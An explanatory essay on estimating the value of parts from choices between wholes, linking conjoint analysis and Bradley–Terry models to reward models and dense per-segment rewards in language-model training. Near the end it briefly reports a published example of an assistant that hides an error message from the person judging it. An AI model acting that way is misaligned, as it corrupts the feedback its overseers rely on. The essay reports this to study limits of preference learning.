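# Estimating the value of parts of AI responses from choices between whole responses

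## What are part-worths, and what is a dense reward?

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods that estimate how much people value each feature of a thing from their choices between whole things. A researcher asks people to choose between two televisions, two flats or two political candidates, and uses many such choices to put a number on the value of features such as the screen, the rent or the candidate's age.

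Developers of language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, have a similar problem. They collect people's choices between whole answers, but many want a value for each part of an answer so that training can reward only the good parts. Psychologists and economists had studied how to estimate the value of parts from judgments of wholes for decades before anyone trained a language model, so their vocabulary is a good place to start.

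### Three part-worths and one choice

Readers of an answer to a medical question, such as whether antibiotics cure a cold, might care about three things: whether it is correct, whether it cites a source, and whether it is short or long. Each of these is an attribute, and the values an attribute can take are its levels, so length has the levels "short" and "long". A profile is a whole answer described by one level of each attribute. Three attributes with two levels each make eight profiles.

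A part-worth is the contribution of one level to the overall utility of a profile, utility being a number that is higher for profiles people like more. Let a correct answer earn 2.0, a cited source 0.8 and shortness 0.4 (the figures are invented), with wrong, unsourced and long all set at zero. Under the additive utility model the utility of a profile is the plain sum:

U = 2.0 × correct + 0.8 × sourced + 0.4 × short

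Each word on the right stands for 1 if the answer has that property and 0 if it lacks it.

| Profile | Utility |
|---|---|
| correct, sourced, short | 3.2 |
| correct, sourced, long | 2.8 |
| correct, unsourced, short | 2.4 |
| correct, unsourced, long | 2.0 |
| wrong, sourced, short | 1.2 |
| wrong, sourced, long | 0.8 |
| wrong, unsourced, short | 0.4 |
| wrong, unsourced, long | 0.0 |

Adding up the part-worths assumes that people value each part the same regardless of what else is in the response. It implies, for example, that a source adds 0.8 to a wrong answer just as it does to a correct one. A reader might well think that a source makes a wrong answer worse by lending it authority, which would be called an interaction. For now, we assume there are no interactions.

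If people always took the profile with the higher utility, the table would settle every choice. They don't, so the model needs a step from utilities to chances. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it with the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

A correct, unsourced, long answer scores 2.0, and a wrong, sourced, short one scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the correct answer wins about 69 times in 100, since 1/(1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. When two answers differ only in length, the short one wins 60 times in 100. The best profile beats the worst 96 times in 100.

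A conjoint study runs this calculation backwards. The researcher sees 69 choices against 31 and takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(69/31), to recover the difference of 0.8. This shows only that the part-worth of correctness, minus that of a source, minus that of shortness, equals 0.8. Part-worths of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1 would satisfy this equation as well as the true ones. Other pairs give other equations, and the part-worths are identified if unlimited data from a given collection of pairs would leave only one possible value for each.

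### Where the method comes from

The idea of inferring values from comparisons is older than the term "part-worth". In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) recounts that leading economists in the audience objected, and that economists made no systematic use of such data to study demand for about forty years afterwards. The mathematics of additive utility came from other work. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gérard Debreu used a theorem about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane. To see the link to utility, put two attributes on the axes of a graph and draw curves through the combinations that a person likes equally well.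 The utility is additive if one can stretch and squeeze the axes until the curves become parallel straight lines. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey reached additive measurement through algebra in 1964. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement*, a later paper on the theory, credits Debreu's work and Luce and Tukey's with introducing it. Both works showed how to get numbers for the parts from only a ranking of the wholes.

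Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Green described their paper as a first attempt to see what the technique could do there, and reported that it already had hundreds of applications in business and government. Early surveys often asked people to rank attributes by importance and rate their levels. This helped firms classify buyers but, according to Ben-Akiva and colleagues, did not reliably predict demand. In two 1983 papers, Jordan Louviere, George Woodworth and David Hensher introduced choice-based conjoint analysis, which replaced the ratings with choices from a menu. For example, a survey might show people several paper towels, each with a price, number of sheets, absorbency, wet strength and brand, and ask which they would buy. Political scientists later adopted randomised designs, in which a computer picks the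 level of each attribute at random for every profile it shows.

What made the menus useful for prediction was a choice model that Daniel McFadden had published in 1974, and it bears on how to read the 0.69 above. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), gives the derivation. Write a person's utility for option i as v_i + e_i, where v_i is the part that people with the same observed characteristics share and e_i is that person's own departure from it, which the analyst cannot see. The person takes the option with the highest total. If the unseen terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the chance that a person drawn at random picks option i is

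P(i) = e^(σ·v_i) / Σ_j e^(σ·v_j)

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. With two options and σ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The number σ is inversely proportional to the spread of the unseen terms: at σ = 3 the same gap of 0.8 gives the correct answer a 92 per cent chance, and as σ grows without limit the option with the higher v always wins.

Thurstone and Luce had treated each person's choice as random, so the same reader might choose differently on different days. McFadden treated each person's choice as fixed, and it looks random only because the analyst doesn't know who they are. Both views lead to the same formula but interpret its probabilities differently. If the probability of choosing the correct answer is 0.69, the psychologists' reading can be that every reader leans towards the correct answer but sometimes chooses the wrong one, while McFadden's is that 31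 readers in 100 firmly prefer the wrong one.

### How developers train a reward model

A reward model is trained to score responses so that the scores predict which ones people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually train a language model with one. They first train the language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers written by people. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single right answer. In the next stage, people therefore see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from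 where it started.

Fitting the reward model is the conjoint study's backwards calculation on a much larger scale. Developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward model's scores as the utilities, and look for the reward model settings that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. This layer computes a weighted sum of features of the text, so it has the same form as the additive utility model. Liu and colleagues point out that if the features stay fixed, the fitting reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

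Reward models differ from conjoint analysis in their features. A conjoint researcher chooses, names, and controls three attributes. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 unnamed features, and training usually changes them along with the weights.

Suppose the current weights are 2.0 for correctness, 0.8 for a source and 0.4 for shortness, and a reader picks a correct, unsourced, long answer over a wrong, sourced, short one. The update that makes this choice more probable raises the weight on correctness by 0.31 (times a small step size) and lowers the other two by the same amount. The 0.31 is the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. Had the reader picked the other answer, all three weights would have moved the opposite way by 0.69. If the current weights are the true part-worths, readers pick the first answer 69% of the time, so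 these movements cancel on average (0.69 × 0.31 = 0.31 × 0.69) and training can settle there. But the single update lowered the weight on a source even though the reader may never have noticed the source, and only choices between other pairs can correct that.

Real pairs differ in several ways at once. In one that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several models, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said its information was current as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the mark records only that it won.

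### Why one score at the end makes learning slow

Liu and colleagues note that many training methods treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action, which earns one reward. But the language model makes several hundred choices in writing a response, one for each token. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, every choice gets credit or blame according to the same final score. This makes a good sentence in a poor answer less likely and a blunder in a good answer more likely. These errors average out only over many answers.

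Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and its score is the sum of their contributions. One sentence either cites a source, which adds 0.8, or doesn't, and the contributions of the other 19 vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because of that variation, estimating the 0.8 from final scores alone with a standard error of 0.4, which is still crude, takes 475 answers, half with the citation and half without. With 40 sentences per answer, it takes 975. If someone could correctly score the citing sentence by itself, one answer of each kind would be enough. Practical algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a prediction of the final score, but they have to learn that prediction from final scores too.

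A dense reward gives each segment of a response its own score, instead of giving one score at the end. A segment is a stretch of text at a particular place in the response, such as a token, phrase or sentence. Dense rewards are meant to speed up learning by assigning credit near the decision that earned it, which depends on the segment scores being right. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and dividing it among 300 tokens produces 300 numbers but adds no human judgement. The basis for preferring one division over another must come from another source, such as patterns across many comparisons, an assumption built into the method, or people and checkers who judge the segments directly.

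### Attributes and segments

So far, "part" has meant either an attribute of the whole response or a segment at a particular place in it. Conjoint analysis estimates the values of attributes and dense rewards assign values to segments, but neither set of values automatically provides the other.

Here is an example answer: "No, antibiotics do not cure a cold. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives the same advice." It is correct, sourced and short, so its utility is 3.2. Which parts of the text account for the 3.2?

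The 0.8 for the source belongs to the third sentence, which is the citation. The 2.0 for correctness is harder to assign because it depends on every sentence being free of error. If the second sentence read "They do shorten one by a few days", the answer would be wrong even though the first sentence, which seems to make it correct, had not changed. The 0.4 for shortness can't be assigned to any sentence, because it comes from text that the model did not write. A developer could add it to the reward for the token that ends the answer, or subtract a small amount for each token before that, but no reader chose between these methods.

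One developer might give 2.0 to the first sentence, nothing to the second and 1.2 to the third. Another might give each sentence a third of the total, about 1.07. Both divisions add up to 3.2, so they imply the same chance of this answer being chosen over any other whole answer. But they would train a language model differently, because the first gives no reward for the explanation about viruses and the second rewards it as much as the citation. Both developers also need an aggregation rule, the assumed formula that combines segment values into an overall value. They used a sum, whereas an average or a minimum would reflect a different assumption about what readers care about.

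Another advantage of attributes is that they recur. "Cites a source" is the same level in answers about colds, vaccines and back pain, so thousands of choices can help estimate its part-worth. A particular sentence may appear only once in the dataset, so a method for dense rewards has to estimate a function that can score new sentences in new contexts, and a sentence's value may depend on what comes before it. A conjoint researcher can also add or remove the source while keeping the rest of the profile fixed, whereas if a sentence is cut from the middle of an argument, the next one may no longer make sense.

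Some reward models score a whole response separately for correctness, sourcing and length. These scores are much closer to part-worths than to a dense reward, because none of them has a position in the text. Results from the conjoint literature apply to them fairly directly, provided that the attributes are well defined and vary enough across the comparisons. Those results provide only part of what token or sentence rewards require, because a developer who knew all three part-worths exactly would still need a rule for where in the answer to assign them.

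## When do overall choices reveal the value of each attribute?

Suppose a reader ranks all eight antibiotic answers and never makes a mistake. Part-worths of 2.0 for correctness, 0.8 for a source and 0.4 for shortness produce the order in the table above, but so do 10, 2 and 1. Any three positive part-worths produce this order if correctness outweighs the other two together and a source outweighs shortness. The complete ranking therefore doesn't show whether correctness is worth two and a half times as much as a source or five times as much.

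Two further kinds of evidence can determine the size of each attribute's value. If attributes vary finely enough, people can say which change in one exactly offsets a change in another, and the theory of conjoint measurement relies on such matches. If people's choices are noisy, the share who pick each option depends on how far apart the options are in value, and choice models and reward models use those shares to estimate values.

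### Using one attribute as a ruler for another

Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end. A rod that matches three copies of a standard rod has length three. Preferences can't be combined this way, and in 1940 the majority of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science declared fundamental measurement impossible in psychology because it lacked such an operation (Narens and Luce, *Measurement*, 1986). Luce and Tukey's 1964 theory avoids the need for one by measuring steps on one attribute against a fixed step on another.

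Length and waiting time are two attributes of an answer that have many levels. A researcher starts from an answer of 400 words after 10 seconds and uses the improvement from a 10-second wait to a 5-second one as the unit of value. The researcher asks a reader what length after 10 seconds would be exactly as good as 400 words after 5 seconds. The reader says 300 words, so cutting 400 words to 300 is worth one unit. The researcher then asks what length after 10 seconds would be as good as 300 words after 5, and the reader says 220. The reader answers 160 when asked the same about 220 words. The lengths 400, 300, 220 and 160 therefore have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. They form a standard sequence, a run of levels that are equally spaced in value though not in words. The researcher can then use a step of length to mark off further steps of waiting time.

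This produces consistent numbers only if the reader's preferences meet several conditions. The letters a, b and c stand for levels of one attribute, and x, y and z for levels of the other. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as", and ~ means "exactly as good as".

- **Weak order.** The reader can compare any two profiles, and the comparisons chain: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Independence.** If (a, x) ≽ (b, x), then (a, y) ≽ (b, y) for every y, and likewise with the attributes swapped. Someone who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates this.
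- **Double cancellation.** If (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).
- **Solvability.** If (a′, x) ≽ (b, y) ≽ (a″, x), there is some level a with (a, x) ~ (b, y).
- **The Archimedean condition.** A standard sequence that stays between two fixed levels has finitely many steps, so no improvement is infinitely larger than another.

Each attribute must also make a difference to at least one comparison. Solvability differs from the other four conditions because additive preferences can violate it. It requires a rich enough set of levels, which an attribute with only the levels "correct" and "wrong" may lack. The original theory assumed that a match always exists, which is often false. For example, a firm that weighs profit against its public image might find no profit large enough to make an investment in cocaine as good as one in software (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2005, *Conjoint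 Measurement Tools for MCDM*). The relaxed version above requires an exact match only where the reader has already found one level too good and another not good enough.

### A ranking that no sum can produce

Double cancellation is the least obvious condition, and its failure is easy to miss. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an order of nine profiles that breaks it. With invented labels for their letters, and 1 as the best rank, the order is:

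| | linked source | named source | no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **correct** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **one slip** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **wrong** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Independence holds because in every column a correct response ranks above one with a single slip, which ranks above a wrong one, and in every row a linked source ranks above a named one, which ranks above none. But no set of part-worths has sums that reproduce the full order of the responses.

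The wrong answer with a named source (rank 7) beats the answer with one slip and no source (rank 8). Under an additive rule, naming a source must therefore be worth more than improving a wrong answer to one with a single slip. The answer with one slip and a linked source (rank 2) also beats the correct answer with a named source (rank 3), so linking a named source must be worth more than removing the last slip. Together, these imply that adding a linked source is worth more than turning a wrong answer into a correct one. A wrong answer with a linked source should then beat a correct answer with no source, but in the table the wrong answer ranks sixth and the correct one ranks fourth.

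Independence keeps the curves in Debreu's graph from crossing, but as Luce and Suppes note in *Representational Measurement Theory* (2002), rescaling the axes cannot turn every set of non-crossing curves into parallel straight lines. Ruling out the exceptions requires a cancellation condition. Later versions of the theory use a weaker one, the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation with "exactly as good as" in place of "at least as good as". It is sufficient when solvability guarantees many exact matches. The nine-profile order has no ties, so it satisfies the Thomsen condition trivially but still has no additive values.

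With three or more attributes that matter, the theorem no longer needs a separate cancellation condition, because independence must hold for groups of attributes as well as single ones. For instance, the choice between a correct answer without a source and a wrong answer with one must be the same whether both are short or both are long. Together with the remaining conditions, this stronger form of independence implies the Thomsen condition.

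### One unit and several zeros

When the conditions hold, there are functions v₁ and v₂ such that

(a, x) ≽ (b, y) exactly when v₁(a) + v₂(x) ≥ v₁(b) + v₂(y)

and they are almost unique. Any other pair of functions that works has the form αv₁ + β₁ and αv₂ + β₂, with the same positive α in both. One may change the unit, but only for all attributes at once, and one may move the zero of each attribute separately. Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit has the same freedom, except that here several thermometers share one size of degree.

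Ratios of differences stay the same under both changes. If going from unsourced to sourced is worth twice as much as going from long to short in one valid set of numbers, it is worth twice as much in all of them. Whether sourced answers have "twice the value" of short ones, with no mention of what they replace, depends on where someone put the zeros. Bouyssou and Pirlot raise a related objection to asking survey respondents which attribute is more important, which they say makes no sense in this model. Length matters little if the choice is between 50 and 60 words and a great deal if it is between 50 and 5,000, so its value can be measured only as a difference between two stated levels.

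Under the theorem, the rule for combining values is partly a matter of convention. If a sum ranks the profiles correctly, so does a product of the exponentials of the same values. For the antibiotic answers, multiplying by 7.4 for correctness, 2.2 for a source and 1.5 for shortness gives the same order as adding 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4. We therefore can't tell from a person's ranking whether they mentally add the values, multiply them or do neither.

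This near-uniqueness depends on fine gradations. When every attribute has only a few levels, each comparison gives an inequality between sums, and often many sets of numbers satisfy all the inequalities. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, with three levels on one attribute and two on the other, the middle level's value can be a third or two thirds of the way between its neighbours' values without changing the rank of any profile. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies the finite cases in which the values are unique. Linear programming can check whether a given finite set of comparisons has an additive solution, although no finite list of axioms covers finite sets of every size.

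Researchers built standard sequences for the loudness of sounds in the early 1970s, but according to Bouyssou and Pirlot, decision analysts seldom build them. People are less sure that two options are exactly equally good than that one is better, they have to judge imaginary options, and a mistake in the first match carries through to every later one. A simpler obstacle in studying readers of text is that some would accept no wrong answer, however short, so no length would make up for an error.

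### What noisy choices add

Choice models need no exact matches, because they use how often people choose each option. Write the utility of a profile as

U = β·x + s·e

where x lists the levels as 1s and 0s, β lists the part-worths, β·x is their sum for that profile, and e is random noise with a fixed spread, following the Gumbel distribution. The number s sets how large the noise is, so McFadden's σ is 1/s. The chance of choosing A over B is then

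P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β/s)·(x_A − x_B))

The part-worths enter only after division by s. Doubling every part-worth and doubling the noise leaves all probabilities as they were, so unlimited data would determine β/s and never β or s alone. Consider three groups of readers:

| Group | True part-worths (correct, sourced, short) | Noise s | Coefficients that choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 0.8, 0.4 | 1 | 2.0, 0.8, 0.4 |
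| 2 | 2.0, 0.8, 0.4 | 2 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 3 | 4.0, 1.6, 0.8 | 2 | 2.0, 0.8, 0.4 |

Groups 1 and 2 place the same value on every attribute, but when two answers differ only in whether they include a source, 69 per cent of group 1 and only 60 per cent of group 2 choose the sourced one. An analyst who reads the coefficients as values would wrongly conclude that group 2 cares half as much about sources. Groups 1 and 3 have different part-worths but make the same choices. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) warns that estimated coefficients mix preference with scale and are not comparable across studies.

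Ratios of coefficients avoid this problem because s cancels. In all three groups, a source is worth twice as much as shortness. If "short" means 100 words fewer and readers mind each extra word equally, all three groups would accept 200 extra words to get a source. A fourth group with coefficients of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 would value a source and shortness equally, and a difference in overall noise level could not explain that. Comparing ratios requires the noise to be the same for all the choices used to estimate one set of coefficients, which may not hold when some raters are more consistent than others. Ratios are also more reliable when the denominator is well away from zero, because a small error in a tiny denominator causes a large error in the ratio.

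The scale affects training. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry model has s fixed at 1, so its scores are in units of the raters' noise. If a second set of raters has the same preferences but twice the noise, the fitted rewards are half as large. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original language model, so the language model learns less from the noisier raters, even with unlimited data.

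Noise also lets a choice model estimate sizes from profiles with only two levels per attribute, where the perfect ranking failed. A response ahead by 0.8 is chosen 69 per cent of the time, and one ahead by 2.0 is chosen 88 per cent of the time. Without noise, both would be chosen every time, the fitted coefficients would grow without limit, and the choices would again give only inequalities. The estimated sizes depend on the assumed shape of the noise. With these percentages, the logistic formula makes correctness worth 2.5 times as much as a source, while normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model, makes it worth about 2.4 times as much.

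### Which comparisons are enough

Let d be the difference x_A − x_B between two profiles, with one entry for each attribute, and let ℓ = ln(P/(1 − P)) be the log-odds of choosing A. The equation that each pair supplies is then

ℓ = d·θ, where θ = β/s

The differences for all the pairs in a study form the rows of a matrix D, and the log-odds form a column ℓ, so ℓ = Dθ. If some nonzero vector v satisfies Dv = 0, then D(θ + v) = Dθ, and the coefficients θ + v predict exactly the same choices as θ. If no such v exists, different coefficients always give different log-odds. So the choices identify θ if and only if D has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many pairs as coefficients, but having that many or more doesn't guarantee it.

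Suppose a language model always writes long answers when it cites a source and short ones when it doesn't. Its answers supply pairs like these:

| Pair | correct | sourced | short | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, sourced, long against correct, unsourced, short | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| correct, sourced, long against wrong, unsourced, short | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.4 |
| correct, unsourced, short against wrong, sourced, long | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.6 |

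The three pairs don't determine the three unknowns, because the last column of differences is always the negative of the one before it. The choices fix the value of correctness at 2.0, but they show only that a source is worth 0.4 more than shortness. Values of 0.8 for a source and 0.4 for shortness fit the choices, but so do 0.4 and 0, or 3.0 and 2.6. Having more raters judge the same pairs would not settle which is right, but adding another kind of pair would, such as two correct, sourced answers of which one is short and the other long. If only a handful of such pairs exist among thousands, the condition holds but the estimates are very imprecise, which is why researchers look for efficient designs.

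In the measurement theorem, each attribute's scale has its own arbitrary zero, so a design matrix with a column for every level lacks full rank. If the analyst gives "short" and "long" a column each, every profile has a 1 in exactly one of them. The differences between two profiles in these columns are therefore always opposite, and adding the same number to both part-worths doesn't change the predicted choices. Analysts usually set the part-worth of one level of each attribute to zero and estimate the rest relative to it, so an attribute with four levels needs three coefficients.

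Anything two options share cancels out in the same way. Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019) shows this by adding 50 to the utilities of both options and getting the same choice probability. If every answer in a dataset is polite, the difference in politeness is zero for every pair, and the choices would be the same whether readers liked or disliked politeness.

Suppose the utility of an answer is c(prompt) + β·x. The prompt's term c also cancels, because both answers respond to the same prompt. A reward model may therefore add 5 to all its scores for questions about colds and subtract 5 for questions about tax without fitting the choices any worse. So if an answer to one question scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, that isn't evidence that the first answer is better. The prompt can still change how much an attribute is worth. If a source adds 0.8 to the utility of a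 medical answer and 0.1 to that of a joke, that difference doesn't cancel, and the analyst can estimate it by giving "sourced" a separate column for each kind of prompt.

### Whether an answer, or a sentence, is worth having

A forced choice can't show whether either option is any good, because anything common to both cancels out. Readers who must choose pick the correct, unsourced, long answer over the wrong, sourced, short one 69 per cent of the time, whether they are pleased with both or would rather have neither.

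A "neither" option supplies the missing reference point. Its utility is defined as zero, and the utility of an answer is c + β·x, where c is the value of getting a wrong, unsourced, long answer instead of no answer. The column for c contains 1 − 1 = 0 in a comparison between two answers but 1 in a comparison between an answer and no answer, which makes c estimable. If c is −1.5, the wrong, sourced, short answer has a utility of 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and 43 per cent of readers choose it over no answer. If c is 1, its utility is 2.2 and 90 per cent choose it. The zero point may differ between readers, because "no answer" may mean silence to one and a visit to the doctor to another.

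A dense reward also has to show whether each part makes the answer better or worse than leaving it out, and a "neither" option for the whole answer doesn't settle this. Suppose all the answers in a dataset end with one of three closing sentences: a citation, advice to see a doctor, or a joke. Choices might show that the citation is worth 0.3 more than the advice and 0.9 more than the joke. Values of 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 would fit those choices, but so would 0.1, −0.2 and −0.8. All three closing sentences improve the answer under the first set of values, but only the citation does under the second. Comparing whole answers with no answer fixes each answer's total value, but subtracting 1.0 from every closing sentence and adding 1.0 to every opening sentence leaves that total unchanged. To tell whether a closing sentence helps, the analyst needs to compare an answer that has it with the same answer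 without it, which in conjoint analysis means including "absent" as one of the levels.

When the data only compare answers of the same length, the arbitrary zero point for sentence rewards can change what a language model learns to do. If every answer has five sentences, adding 0.5 to the reward for each sentence raises both answers' totals by 2.5 and doesn't change the predicted choices. But during training, the language model can vary the length of its answers. A sixth sentence that makes the answer worse by 0.3 now gets a reward of 0.2, so training favours longer, worse answers. Comparisons between answers of different lengths could have revealed the extra 0.5, unless length always varied together with something else readers care about.

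### Why recurring levels make the problem manageable

Ten attributes with four levels each make 1,048,576 profiles. If each profile had a utility unrelated to the rest, a researcher would need to estimate 1,048,575 differences. The additive model has 30 part-worths, three for each attribute, and 30 suitably chosen pairs are enough to identify them. This reduction comes from assuming that a level is worth the same in every profile that contains it. The same assumption lets the researcher use a single column in D for cited sources, whatever the answers are about.

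Data can test the assumption because the model uses only three part-worths to explain the seven utility differences among the eight antibiotic answers, which leaves four predictions that could fail. If the assumption holds, an answer with a source should win 69 per cent of choices against the same answer without one, whether the answers are correct or wrong, and short or long. If it wins 77 per cent among correct answers and 40 per cent among wrong ones, a source has no single part-worth, and the model needs an interaction.

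A level recurs more often when the researcher defines it more broadly. "Sourced" might cover both a link to a national health agency and a link to a stranger's blog, and a coefficient of 0.8 could then hide that readers value one highly and the other hardly at all. Splitting the level in two would reveal this but leave fewer comparisons for each half. If every distinct sentence were its own level, a pair of five-sentence answers whose ten sentences are all different and appear nowhere else in the data would add ten unknown values but only one comparison to estimate them from.

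## Do comparisons of whole responses fix a reward for each segment?

Suppose a three-sentence answer has a total value of 2.0 and a rival answer to the same prompt has a total of 1.2. Readers then choose the three-sentence answer 69 per cent of the time, whichever of these rewards its sentences have:

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
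| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 69% |

A developer who saw the rewards (5, −4, 1) would cut the second sentence, while one who saw (1, 0, 1) would keep it. Comparisons with other responses might show which rewards are right, so it matters how much the rewards can still vary once people have compared every pair of responses.

### Moving value along a response

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe such changes. A state is the situation before a choice, an action is the choice, and a policy gives each action a probability in each state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. The state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. In the Bradley–Terry model, the utility of a response is then the sum of its token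 rewards. The same description works with sentences in place of tokens.

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Start from (1, 0, 1) and let the potential be 4 after the first sentence and 0 everywhere else. The rewards become 1 + 4 − 0 = 5, then 0 + 0 − 4 = −4, then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Potentials of −1 after the first and second sentences give (0, 0, 2) instead. Over a whole response, each potential in the middle enters once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero at the end of every response, the total changes only by −Φ(prompt), which cancels like any other term that depends only on the prompt.

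For text, every change to the rewards that preserves the total for each complete response is a case of potential shaping. If two reward functions agree on those totals, Φ can be defined for each unfinished text as the reward the second function has given so far minus the reward the first has given. The difference between their rewards for a sentence is then the change in Φ over that sentence, and Φ is zero at the end of the response because the totals agree. In chess, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a potential attached to that position affects every game that passes through it. When the state is the whole text so far, only one sequence of words leads to it, so a developer can move reward from one part of a response to another without affecting any response that begins differently.

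For example, suppose an answer has three sentences, with two options for each. A sentence has a separate reward after each possible preceding text, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sentence rewards. Comparing the eight complete answers gives only seven independent differences in total reward. This leaves seven degrees of freedom: a potential for each of the six unfinished answers, and a constant added to every total.

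Restricting the rewards removes much of this freedom. If a sentence must have the same reward at a given place whatever came before it, the 14 rewards become six, and the comparisons fix the difference in reward between the two possible sentences at each place. We can still change (1, 0, 1) to (5, −4, 1), but only by adding 4 to the rewards of both possible first sentences and subtracting 4 from those of both possible second sentences. If rewards depend only on features that recur at different places and in different texts, such as citing a source, even this shift may be impossible. The rank condition for part-worths then applies to the features summed over each response.

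Reward models impose a loose version of this restriction because neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar text. This tendency usually leads a network to one division of the reward among segments, but other divisions would fit the choices equally well. The one it learns may therefore not match how readers value the segments.

### What comparing fragments would add

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds can determine. They call a complete run a trajectory and any stretch of consecutive steps a fragment. A fragment can start anywhere and can be a single step, or even empty, in which case its total reward is zero. For choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, they proved two results:

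- Comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step. Only the rewards of impossible steps remain free.
- Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the rewards only up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach are also free.

Choices between complete trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to one constant shared by all trajectories, a result that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates. If the data only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt again has its own constant.

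Asking raters for scores instead of choices would not fix this. Skalse and colleagues also considered a learner that sees the exact total reward of every complete trajectory, and those totals remove only the ambiguity about the constant. Even a perfectly accurate score of 2.0 for the answer would not help distinguish segment rewards of (1, 0, 1) from (5, −4, 1), because both add up to 2.

Comparisons of single sentences would separate them immediately. Suppose a reader sees the text so far and chooses between adding the next sentence and adding nothing. If "nothing" is worth zero, the three divisions predict these choices:

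| Rewards | Adds sentence 1 | Adds sentence 2 | Adds sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| (0, 0, 2) | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| (5, −4, 1) | 99% | 2% | 73% |

Comparing two complete responses, the full answer and a version that stops after two sentences, gives the same information only with a rule about what stopping is worth, because the token that ends an answer can have a reward too. If the true rewards are (1, 0, 1) and stopping is worth nothing, the shortened answer has a total of 1. The division (0, 0, 2) gives the same total if stopping after the second sentence earns 1. So cutting answers short doesn't remove the ambiguity if a developer lets the end token's reward vary with the text before it.

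The results for both kinds of comparison assume unlimited data and exactly logistic noise. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are finite and that people are unlikely to fit the assumed model perfectly.

### When the division matters

Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Training a language model all the way to the optimal policy meets this test. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For text, this is because shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. The result still holds when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on choices without a separate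 reward model, proves that rewards differing only by a term for the prompt give the same optimal policy under that penalty. *RED* (2024), a method for spreading one score over the tokens of a response, also relies on this invariance.

The guarantee assumes that raters see everything that matters. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and hides an error message from the person judging it. The person then compares what they believe happened, so even the total reward for a whole response can be wrong or impossible to determine.

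It also assumes that training credits each sentence with the rewards that come after it. Suppose that after the first sentence a language model can write an explanation worth 0 or a joke worth −0.5, and that a citation worth 1 follows either. Assigning a potential of 2 to the text that ends with the joke raises the joke's reward to 1.5 and lowers the reward for the citation after it to −1. A training method that adds up the rewards for both sentences still favours the explanation by 0.5, but one that rewards each sentence only for itself now favours the joke by 1.5 to 0. People would make the same choices between complete answers under both sets of rewards.

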